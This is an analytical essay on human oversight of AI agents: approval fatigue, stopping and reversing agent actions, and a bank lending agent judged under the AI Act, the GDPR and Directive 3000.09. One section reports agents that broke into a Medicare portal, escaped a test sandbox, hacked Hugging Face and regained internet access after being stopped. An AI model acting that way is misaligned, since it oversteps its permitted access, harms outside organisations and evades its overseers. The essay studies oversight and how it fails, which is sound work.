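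Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its individual requests. This gives some support to advance authorisation, since people seem more willing to think about a whole task than about each step in a long series. But a user may reject a plan because she prefers a different approach, so the figure doesn't show that people find the dangerous parts of plans.

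### From one recommendation to a whole run

Most of the experiments above gave people one recommendation at a time, with the relevant facts beside it. The professionals in the hiring experiment saw each applicant's age, education, income and other characteristics in the same table as the system's grades. A recruiter who sees only a hiring agent's summary could miss an error even without automation bias because, like the Patriot crew, she never saw the evidence of it.

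The errors may also be harder to see than a command that deletes a database, which looks dangerous by itself. None of these studies tested whether people can find a harmful pattern, such as the retailer's exclusion of parents, across steps that each look reasonable. If people miss most of the obvious dangers, they are unlikely to do better with such patterns.

However, agents can make supervision easier by stopping to ask questions. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. The company cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. But a question directs the overseer's attention to a particular problem, unlike a long series of identical approval requests.

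Unlike many other overseers, programmers can also run the code to see whether it works before they release it, and they usually know what they asked for. Anthropic warns that its findings may not hold in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. A recruiter can't find out whether a rejected applicant would have been a good manager. The people in Anthropic's data were also mostly supervising work done for themselves, whereas a recruiter oversees decisions about strangers for an employer who wants the job filled.

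### Training, workload and planted errors

Defenders of human oversight can reply that most of these people worked in poor conditions, with little time, no feedback and no preparation for the task. The EDPS partly agrees. Its 2025 report, which gives practical advice and no legal interpretation, adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. The overseer needs a means to intervene, access to the relevant information, real freedom to overrule the system, and intentions that fit the role.

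Two of the report's examples show how an organisation can take that freedom away, in ways that better displays wouldn't have fixed. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the formal right to change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or forbade changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients, many employees passed the notices on without proper review because management set targets for volume.

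The report therefore asks employers to provide decent working conditions and enough time for review, and to ensure that nobody fears the consequences of overruling the machine. It also recommends that systems show how confident they are in each result and hand unclear cases to a human. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS says the organisation should treat the system as if it were operating by itself.

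The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns this advice into specific measures for EU institutions, including a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during oversight, rotation between tasks, and regular tests in which staff decide without the system's help. It also recommends planting false results and recording how quickly and accurately people respond. The checklist is a self-assessment tool and does not report results, and the evidence for its measures is uneven.

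Researchers have studied training the longest. Green cites studies in which training reduced some aspects of automation bias but didn't eliminate it, and in which the bias persisted even when people were explicitly told to verify the machine's output. Training is therefore worthwhile, but a recruiter's course certificate is weak evidence that she will catch errors. The content of the training matters too, as the Patriot crews' training shows.

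The evidence on workload limits is indirect. In the coding experiment, testers grew less careful as requests accumulated, which supports a limit, but nobody compared a group that had a limit with one that didn't. Even early on, the testers caught only 17% of dangerous commands, so a limit that kept them at that rate would still have let through about five in six.

A second reviewer for important decisions, which the checklist also recommends, might help less than expected. If each reviewer independently catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, together they will catch about 25%. If they tend to miss the same commands, the second reviewer adds even less.

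Planting errors is a well-proven way to measure oversight, since the coding experiment did exactly that. The experiment wasn't designed to test whether planted errors also keep overseers alert. They are easier to use with a single recommendation than with an agent. The retailer could slip a few wrongly rejected applications into a recruiter's queue, but to test whether she notices a discriminatory filter, it would have to plant the filter and build a realistic agent run around it.

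If a recruiter catches 15 of 20 planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. An employer that wants a more precise figure needs to plant more errors, test more recruiters or test for longer, but if it plants too many errors, people will start to expect them. The employer should also count the correct results that a recruiter rejects, because otherwise someone who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

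Measuring overseers' performance could also give them the feedback that the professionals in the hiring experiment lacked. The longer report on that experiment, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), recommends showing people data on their performance and biases, guiding them on when to override, and monitoring the outcomes of their decisions, though the experiment tested none of these measures. The checklist's suggestion to track how often people override the system needs particular care, because the American judges often overrode theirs and made the results worse.

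Any company that asks staff to approve an agent's actions could repeat the coding experiment on its own system without waiting for more research. The experiment needed one altered request per session and a record of each answer. If the company's trained overseers miss most of the planted errors, it should give the agent less to do. Similarly, the EDPS says that if a system needs frequent human correction to avoid harm, nobody should put it into use until its designers have dealt with the risks.

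## Stopping an agent and undoing what it has done

An overseer who notices an error needs a way to act on it. She might refuse what the agent proposes, halt the run, make sure the halt leaves nothing dangerous half done, or reverse what the agent has already done. A system can offer one of these powers without the others. If a clerk halts the wholesaler's agent after it has sent twenty payment reminders, she prevents it from sending more, but twenty customers have already received one.

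| Power | AI Act, Article 14 | GDPR, Article 22 | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse an output | Yes | Only where a company relies on human involvement to stay outside the article | Yes, where an operator selects the targets |
| Halt a run | Yes | No | Partly: the weapon must end an engagement that would exceed its limits, or ask the operator |
| Leave a safe state | Yes | No | No general rule, but a supervisor must be able to end an engagement before unacceptable damage |
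| Reverse the effects | The output, but not clearly its effects | The decision, if the person contests it successfully | No |

Article 14 goes furthest, but the European Commission's text lets the overseer reverse the system's "output", which may not cover all of its effects. If an agent's output is an instruction to a bank, the provider clearly has to let the overseer cancel it. It is less clear that the provider must also make the money recoverable once the bank has acted. The GDPR has a similar gap, because a job applicant can win a review after someone else has started the job. Nobody can reverse a missile strike, so the directive has no rule on reversal and its safeguards have to work before the strike.

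### What it takes to halt an agent

To stop an agent, the overseer first shuts down the software that carries out the model's tool calls, so that the model gets no further turns. If a timer starts the agent every hour, the overseer has to switch off the timer too.

The next step is to withdraw the agent's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give it access to other systems. The agent may have copied a key into a program that keeps running on another machine after the agent stops. Some keys also stay valid until they expire, so the owner of each system has to cancel them there.

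Ending an agent's process doesn't necessarily end those of the agents it started, and the overseer can't stop these other agents if nobody kept a list of them. The retailer whose hiring agent sent 300 applications to a vetting company could block further transfers, but only the vetting company could halt its own agent.

Finally, somebody has to deal with transactions the agent has started but not finished. Withdrawing the agent's credentials can get in the way of this. If the agent has reserved a delivery van and loses access before it can cancel, the reservation stands. The firm therefore needs to give a person or a simple clean-up program separate access to each system, which still works after the agent's access has ended.

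### A stop in the middle of a payment run

Suppose the wholesaler's agent pays 30 suppliers on a Friday afternoon. For each one, it sends the bank an instruction. The bank debits the wholesaler's account, the supplier's bank credits the supplier's account, and the agent marks the invoice as paid in the ledger.

The thirteenth payment is €8,000 to a pallet maker. The clerk presses stop just after the money has left the wholesaler's account and before the pallet maker's bank has recorded it. The agent shuts down immediately. Twelve payments are complete and seventeen haven't begun. The €8,000 is in neither account, and the ledger shows the invoice as unpaid. It will stay that way even if the money arrives ten minutes later, because the agent is no longer running to update it.

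Payments can still go wrong after the stop button has worked perfectly. When the clerk restarts the agent on Monday, it finds the invoice still marked as unpaid in the ledger and sends the pallet maker another €8,000. She could prevent this by marking the invoice as paid herself. But if the pallet maker's bank has meanwhile returned the first payment because of a wrong account number, the pallet maker gets nothing and nobody looks into it.

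Within a single database, software can treat the two halves of a transfer as one unit, so that both take effect or neither does. The wholesaler can't get that guarantee across two banks and its own ledger, but it can give each payment a unique reference, which lets its bank reject a repeat. It can also have the agent log each payment before sending the instruction. After a stop, the clerk would see one open payment and could ask the bank what happened to it.

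She also has to decide whether that payment should go through, which depends on why she stopped the run. If the agent was paying suppliers in the wrong order, it is safest to let the thirteenth payment finish and not start the fourteenth. If she has just learned that a fraudster replaced the pallet maker's account number, she needs the bank to block the payment at once. One button can't do both, so a better design would offer "finish this payment, then stop" and "freeze everything", and show a list of open payments after either.

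Neither button affects the first twelve payments. If the agent made each of them twice, the clerk has to recover the money from each supplier separately.

### Which actions need approval first

How much a stop or a later correction can achieve depends on what the agent has been doing. Its actions fall into three classes:

| Class | Examples | Ways to undo a mistake | When a human should check |
|---|---|---|---|
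| Reversible | Adding a note to a customer's record, moving an application to another folder | Restore the earlier version | After the run |
| Reversible at a cost | Paying a supplier, ordering stock | Ask for the money back, pay a cancellation fee | Before the action, if mistakes cost more than checks |
| Irreversible | Disclosing private data, deleting the only copy of a file, firing a weapon | None, though the organisation may apologise or pay compensation | Before the action, unless the harm would be trivial |

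The last row needs its exception for cases like payment reminders. An unnecessary reminder does little harm, so the clerk can approve the wording and the list of customers once instead of approving each of the 34 emails.

In the middle class, a rough calculation shows where approval is worthwhile. If p is the probability that an action is wrong, c the probability that the reviewer catches the mistake, L the cost of undoing it and r the cost of one review, then approval pays for itself when:

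p × c × L > r

Suppose one payment in 200 is wrong, a wrong payment costs €1,000 to put right, and reviewing a payment takes €2 of the clerk's time. If she catches every mistake, each review saves €5 on average, which is more than it costs. If she catches only 13.6%, the rate at which testers stopped dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, each review saves 68 cents, which is less than it costs. The wholesaler would then do better to limit the cost of each mistake, for example by capping the size of payments the agent can make.

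The formula is less useful for irreversible actions, because the harm may fall on people outside the firm and have no sensible price. The agent should need a reviewer's approval before taking such an action. If reviewers miss most mistakes, the firm shouldn't give the agent the tool that makes the action possible.

An action's class can also change over time. A payment is easy to cancel while it waits in the bank's queue, expensive to recover once the supplier has it, and perhaps impossible to recover if the supplier goes bankrupt. Designers can add delays to keep actions reversible for longer. If the retailer's hiring agent holds its rejections for a day, a recruiter can withdraw any of them without the applicant knowing, but the delay helps only if somebody looks at the rejections during that day. Backups similarly let people restore deleted files.

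Sorting actions one by one misses harm that builds up across many actions. If the correspondence agent that Baum and colleagues describe declines a student's meeting requests for a month, each meeting could be rearranged, but the student may already have missed a deadline. An advance authorisation could therefore cap the number of similar actions the agent may take before a human reviews them together, even if each is easy to undo.

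### Two intrusions that OpenAI noticed late

A supervisor must notice that an agent needs to be stopped before they can stop it. Baum and colleagues draw on Sheridan's theory of supervisory control, which came from research on how people supervise automated machinery. The theory divides the supervisor's work into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. They consider monitoring the hardest of these to do well for long, because attention drifts and people get used to anomalies. Two incidents in 2026 show how much time can pass before anyone intervenes.

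Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. These details come from documents tabled in Australia's parliament and summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australia's defence minister said the portal held aggregated figures, not individual medical histories (Jose and Thomas, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, 2026). OpenAI reported finding no evidence of access to patient records.

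OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, nearly eight weeks later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the team found it in a review of past runs that the company began after the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff there opened the email almost 36 hours later. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that Australia might not have discovered the breach without that email.

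The attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, was much larger. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated test environment and searched other companies' systems for answers to their tasks. They broke into Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts that Hugging Face caught and contained the attack itself and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. An alert at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity on 19 July, and the company traced the attack to its own agents the next day.

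OpenAI could have shut down either set of agents at any moment. In the Medicare case, this didn't help, because the intrusion was almost certainly long over when the company learned of it. It helped a little more in July. By the time of the alert, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained control of part of its research systems. The company began stopping the evaluation runs that day, which was about six days too late for Hugging Face.

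Hugging Face could see the attack but could only shut the agents out. OpenAI could halt them but didn't know what they were doing. An overseer's display might not have revealed the attack to OpenAI, because the clearest signs were on somebody else's computers. Outsiders need to be able to tell whose agent they are dealing with and to reach a person who can stop it. Warnings sent to outsiders can also go astray, as the Australian email shows. Public authorities are no better placed to intervene. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that occasional checks don't give regulators the tools to oversee agents and step in when necessary.

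Both cases involved internal agents with fewer safeguards than public products, so neither is typical of the agents that companies sell. OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions it uses in ChatGPT. But the delays had causes that could easily arise at an ordinary company. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a security incident on 5 July didn't grasp the significance of this. They removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the affected system and let the evaluations resume. By 8 July the agents had regained internet access and were exchanging messages again.

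OpenAI interrupted the agents before the attack, but it resumed the evaluations without understanding what the agents had been doing, and so gave up the time to investigate that a stop provides. It has since introduced clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Article 14 requires a way to halt the system but sets no conditions for restarting it.

OpenAI's automatic monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes while it works, weren't running on these evaluations. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is plausible but probably too optimistic, because the company used lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour.

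Late detection also makes it harder to undo the damage. A firm can replace a stolen password in minutes, but only after it learns of the theft. Some of OpenAI's agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset, and deleting the dataset wouldn't erase copies that others had already downloaded. In October, OpenAI was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, at more than $500,000 a day, to find out what else its agents had done. It had notified over 100 organisations.

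Kwon told the Australian hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unauthorised use of the internet. He said this allowed the company to report another intrusion to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That is much faster than the 83 days between the Medicare breach and the email, but the time taken to notify a victim doesn't show how quickly OpenAI stopped the agent.

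For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule is stricter than anything in Article 14, which sets no response time, and it rightly makes a pause the default when staff are unsure. Half an hour is still long for an agent that can make 2,000 tool calls in a few minutes. OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger a fully automatic shutdown. That would be faster, but the designers would have to decide in advance what the software should do with any action still in progress.

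## One lending agent judged by all three standards

Suppose a bank in the EU uses an AI agent to handle applications for consumer loans. The agent gathers each applicant's records, assesses their credit, decides whether to lend, writes to the applicant and, if it approves the loan, opens the account. On a typical day it handles 400 applications, approving 280 and refusing 120. It makes 25 tool calls for each application, or 10,000 in all. These figures are illustrative.

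The bank is considering three designs for human oversight:

- **Call approval.** The software holds every tool call until an employee approves it.
- **Decision review.** The agent gathers records and assesses credit by itself, but a loan officer reviews each proposed decision before the applicant hears of it.
- **Flagged review.** Software picks out 20 doubtful cases a day for a loan officer, and the agent completes the other 380 alone.

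### How many people each design needs

An employee who takes 30 seconds per tool call needs about 83 hours to approve 10,000 of them, so the bank would need eleven people working eight-hour shifts. Reviewing 400 decisions at six minutes each takes 40 hours, so the bank would need five loan officers. Reviewing 20 flagged cases at 15 minutes each takes five hours, which one officer can do in a shift.

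These figures assume that the loan officers do nothing but review decisions. The AEPD warns that reviewers often have other tasks, which can make supervision impossible in practice. If each officer spends two hours a day on the phone to customers, reviewing the decisions takes seven officers instead of five.

Under call approval, employees spend twelve and a half minutes on each application, twice as long as under decision review. But if the software splits the 25 requests among eleven employees, none of them sees the whole application. The bank could send all the requests for one applicant to the same person, who would then get to know the case, but the work would still take 83 hours in total.

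### How many errors get through

Assume that each tool call has a 0.2% chance of a harmful error, such as reading an annual salary as a monthly one. A case is free of errors only if all 25 calls go right. If errors are independent of each other, the share of cases with at least one is:

1 − 0.998²⁵ ≈ 4.9%

So an agent that gets 998 calls in 1,000 right still mishandles about one application in twenty, or 19.5 a day.

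If loan officers catch 60% of the faulty cases they see, about 8 faulty cases a day go uncaught under decision review. Flagged review also depends on how many faulty cases are flagged. If the flags include 70% of them, officers see 13.7 a day and catch 8.2, so about 11 go uncaught, including those never flagged. The table shows the results at other catch rates. For call approval, the catch rate is the share of harmful calls that employees stop.

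| | Call approval | Decision review | Flagged review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time per day | 83 hours | 40 hours | 5 hours |
| Faulty cases left if people catch 90% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 7.2 |
| If they catch 60% | 7.9 | 7.8 | 11.3 |
| If they catch 30% | 13.8 | 13.7 | 15.4 |
| If they catch 13.6% | 16.9 | 16.9 | 17.7 |

The last row uses the rate at which testers stopped dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. Loan officers reviewing whole cases might do better, but if they don't, the bank pays for 35 more hours a day than under flagged review and prevents less than one extra faulty case. Call approval is the worst option at every rate in the table because it takes twice as long as decision review and achieves the same result.

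The assumption that the flags include 70% of the faulty cases is generous, because nearly 14 of the 20 flagged cases would have to be faulty, whereas 20 cases picked at random would include only one. If the flags include only 30% of the faulty cases, reviewing them at the 60% catch rate leaves 16 faulty cases a day uncaught. The bank also can't rely on the agent alone to flag cases, because an agent that has misread a salary may still rate the figure as reliable. The bank would need separate checks, such as software that compares the salary on the payslip with the payments into the applicant's account.

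### When errors have a common cause

The formula that gives 19.5 faulty cases assumes that errors in tool calls are independent, but real errors often occur in groups. Within one application, a misread salary can lead to a wrong score, a wrong letter and a wrong account. If the day's 20 or so harmful calls occur in groups of four, they affect only about five applicants, though each applicant's file contains more errors.

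Errors that affect many applications at once are more dangerous. Suppose the tax authority changes the layout of its income statements, and the agent reads the income of all 60 self-employed applicants that day as zero and refuses them all. The flagging software may use the same wrong figure and flag none of them, so flagged review would leave all 60 refusals in place.

Decision review could do much better here, because an officer who recognises the cause in one file can correct the rest. If each faulty file gives an officer an independent 10% chance of realising that the layout has changed, the chance that nobody realises it in 60 files is 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%. If flagged review happened to include three of those files, the chance would be about 73%.

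But the officers' mistakes may have a common cause too. If all five read the agent's summary, which reports no income, they may accept it in all 60 cases. A 60% catch rate measured on ordinary days is then a poor guide, because the officers are more likely to correct all 60 cases or none than to correct 36.

### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 will apply to this agent from December 2027, but it doesn't prescribe any of the three designs. The European Commission's consolidated text lists five abilities for the overseer, and each design supports some of them better than others.

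**Understanding and monitoring, paragraph 4(a).** Under call approval, an employee can see the agent's request to open an income statement but not that refusals have doubled since the morning. A loan officer who reviews decisions understands each case better, but she may also miss a trend because she sees only 80 of the day's 400 files. Both designs need a display of daily totals. Flagged review needs one most, because without it the officer would know nothing about 380 of the applicants.

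**Automation bias, paragraph 4(b).** An employee who approves calls gets 960 requests in a shift, about two of them harmful. A loan officer who reviews decisions gets 80 cases, about four of them faulty, while the officer who reviews flags gets 20, about 14 of them faulty. A reviewer who finds one fault in every 500 requests will probably stop looking, while one who finds a fault in most files has good reason to continue, so the three designs are unlikely to have the same catch rate. If the officer who reviews flags catches more than 86% of the faulty cases she is given, she leaves fewer errors than five colleagues who catch 60% of all faulty cases. However, she may come to assume that unflagged cases are sound.

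Call approval is a weak way to meet paragraph 4(c), on interpreting the output, because the credit assessment may never appear as a request for approval. The other two designs let loan officers interpret a score if the bank explains it and shows them the documents behind it.

Under paragraph 4(d), the overseer must be able to override or reverse the agent's decisions "in any particular situation", which creates a problem when the officer reviews only flagged cases. She must also be able to open any of the 380 other cases and change the result, so the agent can't write to applicants as soon as it decides. A delay of a few hours would give her time to do this.

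Approvals are harder to reverse than refusals. The bank can correct a wrong refusal with an apology and an offer. But under the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, reproduced by the legal database Lawplayer, a lender can't cancel an agreement, or change it to the borrower's detriment, because it assessed the borrower's creditworthiness incorrectly. The only exception is for borrowers who knowingly withheld or falsified information. Member states must apply these rules from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ CCD II* (2023). An officer can therefore stop a bad loan only before the bank concludes the agreement.

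**Stopping in a safe state, paragraph 4(e).** Under call approval, the agent halts as soon as employees stop approving its calls, but it may already have told an applicant that she has the loan without having opened the account. All three designs need the same rule for a stop, which is to complete the cases in which the applicant has already received an approval and hold the rest.

Paragraph 1 also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively". At a 60% catch rate, decision review removes 60% of the faulty cases and flagged review removes 42%. At a 13.6% catch rate, those figures fall to about 14% and 10%. A bank would struggle to call its oversight effective if its trained staff missed nine in ten faulty cases. Because oversight must suit the risk, a bank that lends €500 at a time could justify flagged review more easily than one that lends €50,000.

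### Article 22, clause by clause

**Solely automated decisions, paragraph 1.** Decision review can take all 400 decisions outside Article 22 if the loan officers' part in them is meaningful. Time is one of the AEPD's criteria, and six minutes per decision may be enough. An officer would read a 15-page application at two and a half pages a minute, compared with 21 pages a minute in the AEPD's example of an impossible workload.

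The officer also needs software that can analyse the information in the format the automated system used, or convert it into one she can work with. An agent can read a year of bank transactions as raw data, but an officer cannot review them in six minutes unless the software sorts them into salary, rent and debt payments. Without that help, she would rely on the agent's score, and under SCHUFA a score on which the bank draws strongly can itself count as the decision.

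With call approval, a human approves every step, but the decision may still be solely automated. An employee who approves sending a letter hasn't considered whether the applicant can afford the loan. The design passes only if one person sees the whole application and has the authority to hold the letter when she disagrees with its content.

Under flagged review, a loan officer decides 20 cases and the agent decides the other 380 with no human involvement. The 380 include approvals as well as refusals, because a loan agreement also has legal effects.

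The bank needs an exception for those 380 decisions. It would struggle to argue that automation is necessary for the contract, since five loan officers could review everything. Consent is more promising, provided the bank has officers available for the few applicants who prefer a human assessment.

Consumer-credit law widens the protection that the GDPR gives after a solely automated refusal. In Lawplayer's text, the right to human intervention applies whenever the credit assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data", without the word "solely". Even a bank that uses decision review will therefore have to explain the assessment and its logic clearly to applicants who ask. If six of the 120 refused applicants ask each day and each request takes half an hour, every design needs three more hours of work a day.

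**Sensitive data, paragraph 4.** A bank statement can reveal union fees, donations to a church or payments to a clinic. Under flagged review, the bank should therefore have ordinary software remove those payees' names before the agent reads the statement. Paragraph 4 does not apply to the bank under decision review, but the GDPR's general rules on sensitive data still do, so the software is useful there too.

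The European Commission and the EU's data-protection board are preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together. In June, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, wrote in *A view from Brussels* (2026) that it expected a first draft soon and that the final version could follow by the end of the year.

### The Pentagon's directive in a bank

Directive 3000.09 doesn't bind a bank, so the comparison can only test whether its approach would help. Under call approval and decision review, the agent resembles a semi-autonomous weapon, because a human makes each choice. Under flagged review, it resembles an operator-supervised autonomous weapon in the 380 cases it decides alone, provided that the officer can intervene in time. Of the two kinds of weapon, only the autonomous one normally needs senior approval, so flagged review would need the most work before launch, although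 it takes the fewest hours of review each day.

**Prior testing.** The Department of Defense assigns an under secretary to oversee "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomous weapons. Before running any test, a bank could likewise set the highest error rate it will accept, so that nobody can adjust the standard to fit the result.

Suppose the lender tests the agent on 400 past applications, one day's worth, which involve 10,000 tool calls, and finds 20 harmful errors. The measured error rate is 0.2% per call, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.12% to 0.31%, or between 12 and 30 faulty cases a day. A test of this size is therefore too small to estimate the rate precisely. The lender's adversarial tests would use applications with forged payslips, or with documents that contain hidden instructions to the agent.

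Testing can achieve more than review. If engineers use the results to halve the error rate to 0.1% per call, faulty cases fall to 9.9 a day before any human review, which is fewer than remain after flagged review at the original rate.

**Fixed limits.** A bank could limit its agent much as a captain limits automatic defences by time and area. It could restrict the agent to loans below €15,000, applicants with a year of income records, 400 decisions a day and a list of permitted data sources. The list of sources also has a legal basis. According to a summary from the European Parliament, the consumer-credit rules require relevant and accurate information on income and expenses, and social networks don't count as an external source. An agent with a web browser would need a technical block on social networks, because it might otherwise look applicants up there.

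**A duty to stop and ask.** Like a weapon that reaches its limits, the bank's agent could hold a case when the payslip and the bank statement differ by more than 10%, and hold all letters when refusals exceed 150 in a day. Refusals normally vary around 120 a day and would very rarely reach 150. On the day of the misread tax statements, they would total about 162, because the agent would refuse all 60 self-employed applicants instead of the usual 18. The count would catch the failure that the flags missed, but only if the letters are still waiting when it passes 150.

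The duty suits a bank better than a warship because most loan applicants can wait until the next morning. The bank can therefore set much tighter limits and accept many more false alarms.

**Senior sign-off.** The head of lending, the chief risk officer and the head of compliance could approve the agent before engineers build it and again before launch. For the second approval, they would want results, including evidence that loan officers can understand the display and change decisions. Like the Pentagon's reviewers, they work for the organisation that wants the system, so their sign-off cannot replace an outside check.

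**Retesting after changes.** The bank would test the agent again after a new model, a new type of loan or a new group of customers. Before fielding a weapon, the Defense Department also requires monitoring for changes in "operational environment, data inputs, and use". Monitoring matters for the misread tax statements, where the agent's software stayed the same and only its input changed. A bank that replaces the underlying model four times a year would have to retest the agent each time, which is a reason to replace the model less often.

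The directive would still give a refused applicant no way to object, and no rule in it fixes the share of cases a human must see. The United States has since opposed such a rule for weapons internationally. At UN talks in September 2026, it and Russia got two requirements removed from a draft text, one for a person to verify AI-identified targets and one for predictable operation, according to *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul that relays a Washington Post report. A bank that wants a model to follow should use the 2023 version of the directive, even if the pending update turns out weaker.

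### The verdicts side by side

| | Article 14 | Article 22 | Directive 3000.09, by analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call approval | Accepts, if employees also see whole cases and daily totals | Accepts only if one person with authority considers the whole application | Accepts after testing, without senior sign-off |
| Decision review | Accepts, if officers catch enough errors | Accepts without an exception, if the review is meaningful | Accepts after testing, without senior sign-off |
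| Flagged review | Accepts, if the officer can reach the other 380 cases in time | Rejects for the 380, unless an exception and its safeguards apply | Accepts after testing and senior sign-off, within fixed limits |
| Leaves unanswered | What share of errors people must catch | How long a review must take, and whether it must improve decisions | How many cases a human must see, and what an applicant can do about a refusal |

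### A design that borrows from all three

A combined design would start with the kind of preparation the directive requires. Three executives would approve the agent's purpose, loan limit and data sources, and the bank would test the agent against an error rate set in advance. An ordinary formula would calculate the credit score so that the bank could explain it, and the agent would gather the documents and write the letters.

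Because of Article 22, most of the human time goes to reviewing refusals. A loan officer reviews each of the 120 proposed refusals, with the original documents in front of her, before the applicant hears anything. The agent can complete approvals by itself if the applicant has explicitly agreed to an automated decision. These automatic approvals don't indirectly decide the other cases, because giving one person a loan doesn't take one away from someone else, whereas giving one candidate a place on an interview list leaves fewer places for the others.

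The tools come from Article 14. Officers see daily totals, can open any case and can stop the agent without leaving a loan half made. They also review 20 flagged approvals before the bank concludes the agreement, because it can't cancel a mistaken loan afterwards. Reviewing ten more approvals, picked at random, helps the bank estimate how many faults the flags miss. Planting errors would show whether the officers really catch 60%.

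| Task | Cases per day | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every refusal | 120 | 6 | 12.0 |
| Review flagged approvals | 20 | 15 | 5.0 |
| Check approvals picked at random | 10 | 6 | 1.0 |
| Decide likely approvals for people who declined automation | 14 | 6 | 1.4 |
| Answer requests after a refusal | 6 | 30 | 3.0 |
| Total | | | 22.4 |

The bank needs three loan officers for this work. Decision review would take 43 hours, or six officers, once the requests that follow refusals are included.

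If faults are equally common among approvals and refusals, and the flags include 70% of the faulty approvals, the combined design leaves about 10 faulty cases a day. That is only one fewer than flagged review leaves, and the combined design takes nearly three times as many hours. The extra time mainly ensures that a human takes part in every refusal. Testing reduces faults more. If it halves the error rate, about five faulty cases remain, fewer than decision review leaves with the untested agent.

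About three-quarters of the remaining errors would be approvals, and some of the borrowers approved by mistake would owe money they can't repay. The bank could reduce the harm by starting with small loans and raising the limit only after the random checks show how common bad approvals are. This would be slow, because at these rates an officer checking ten approvals a day would find a bad one about once every two weeks.
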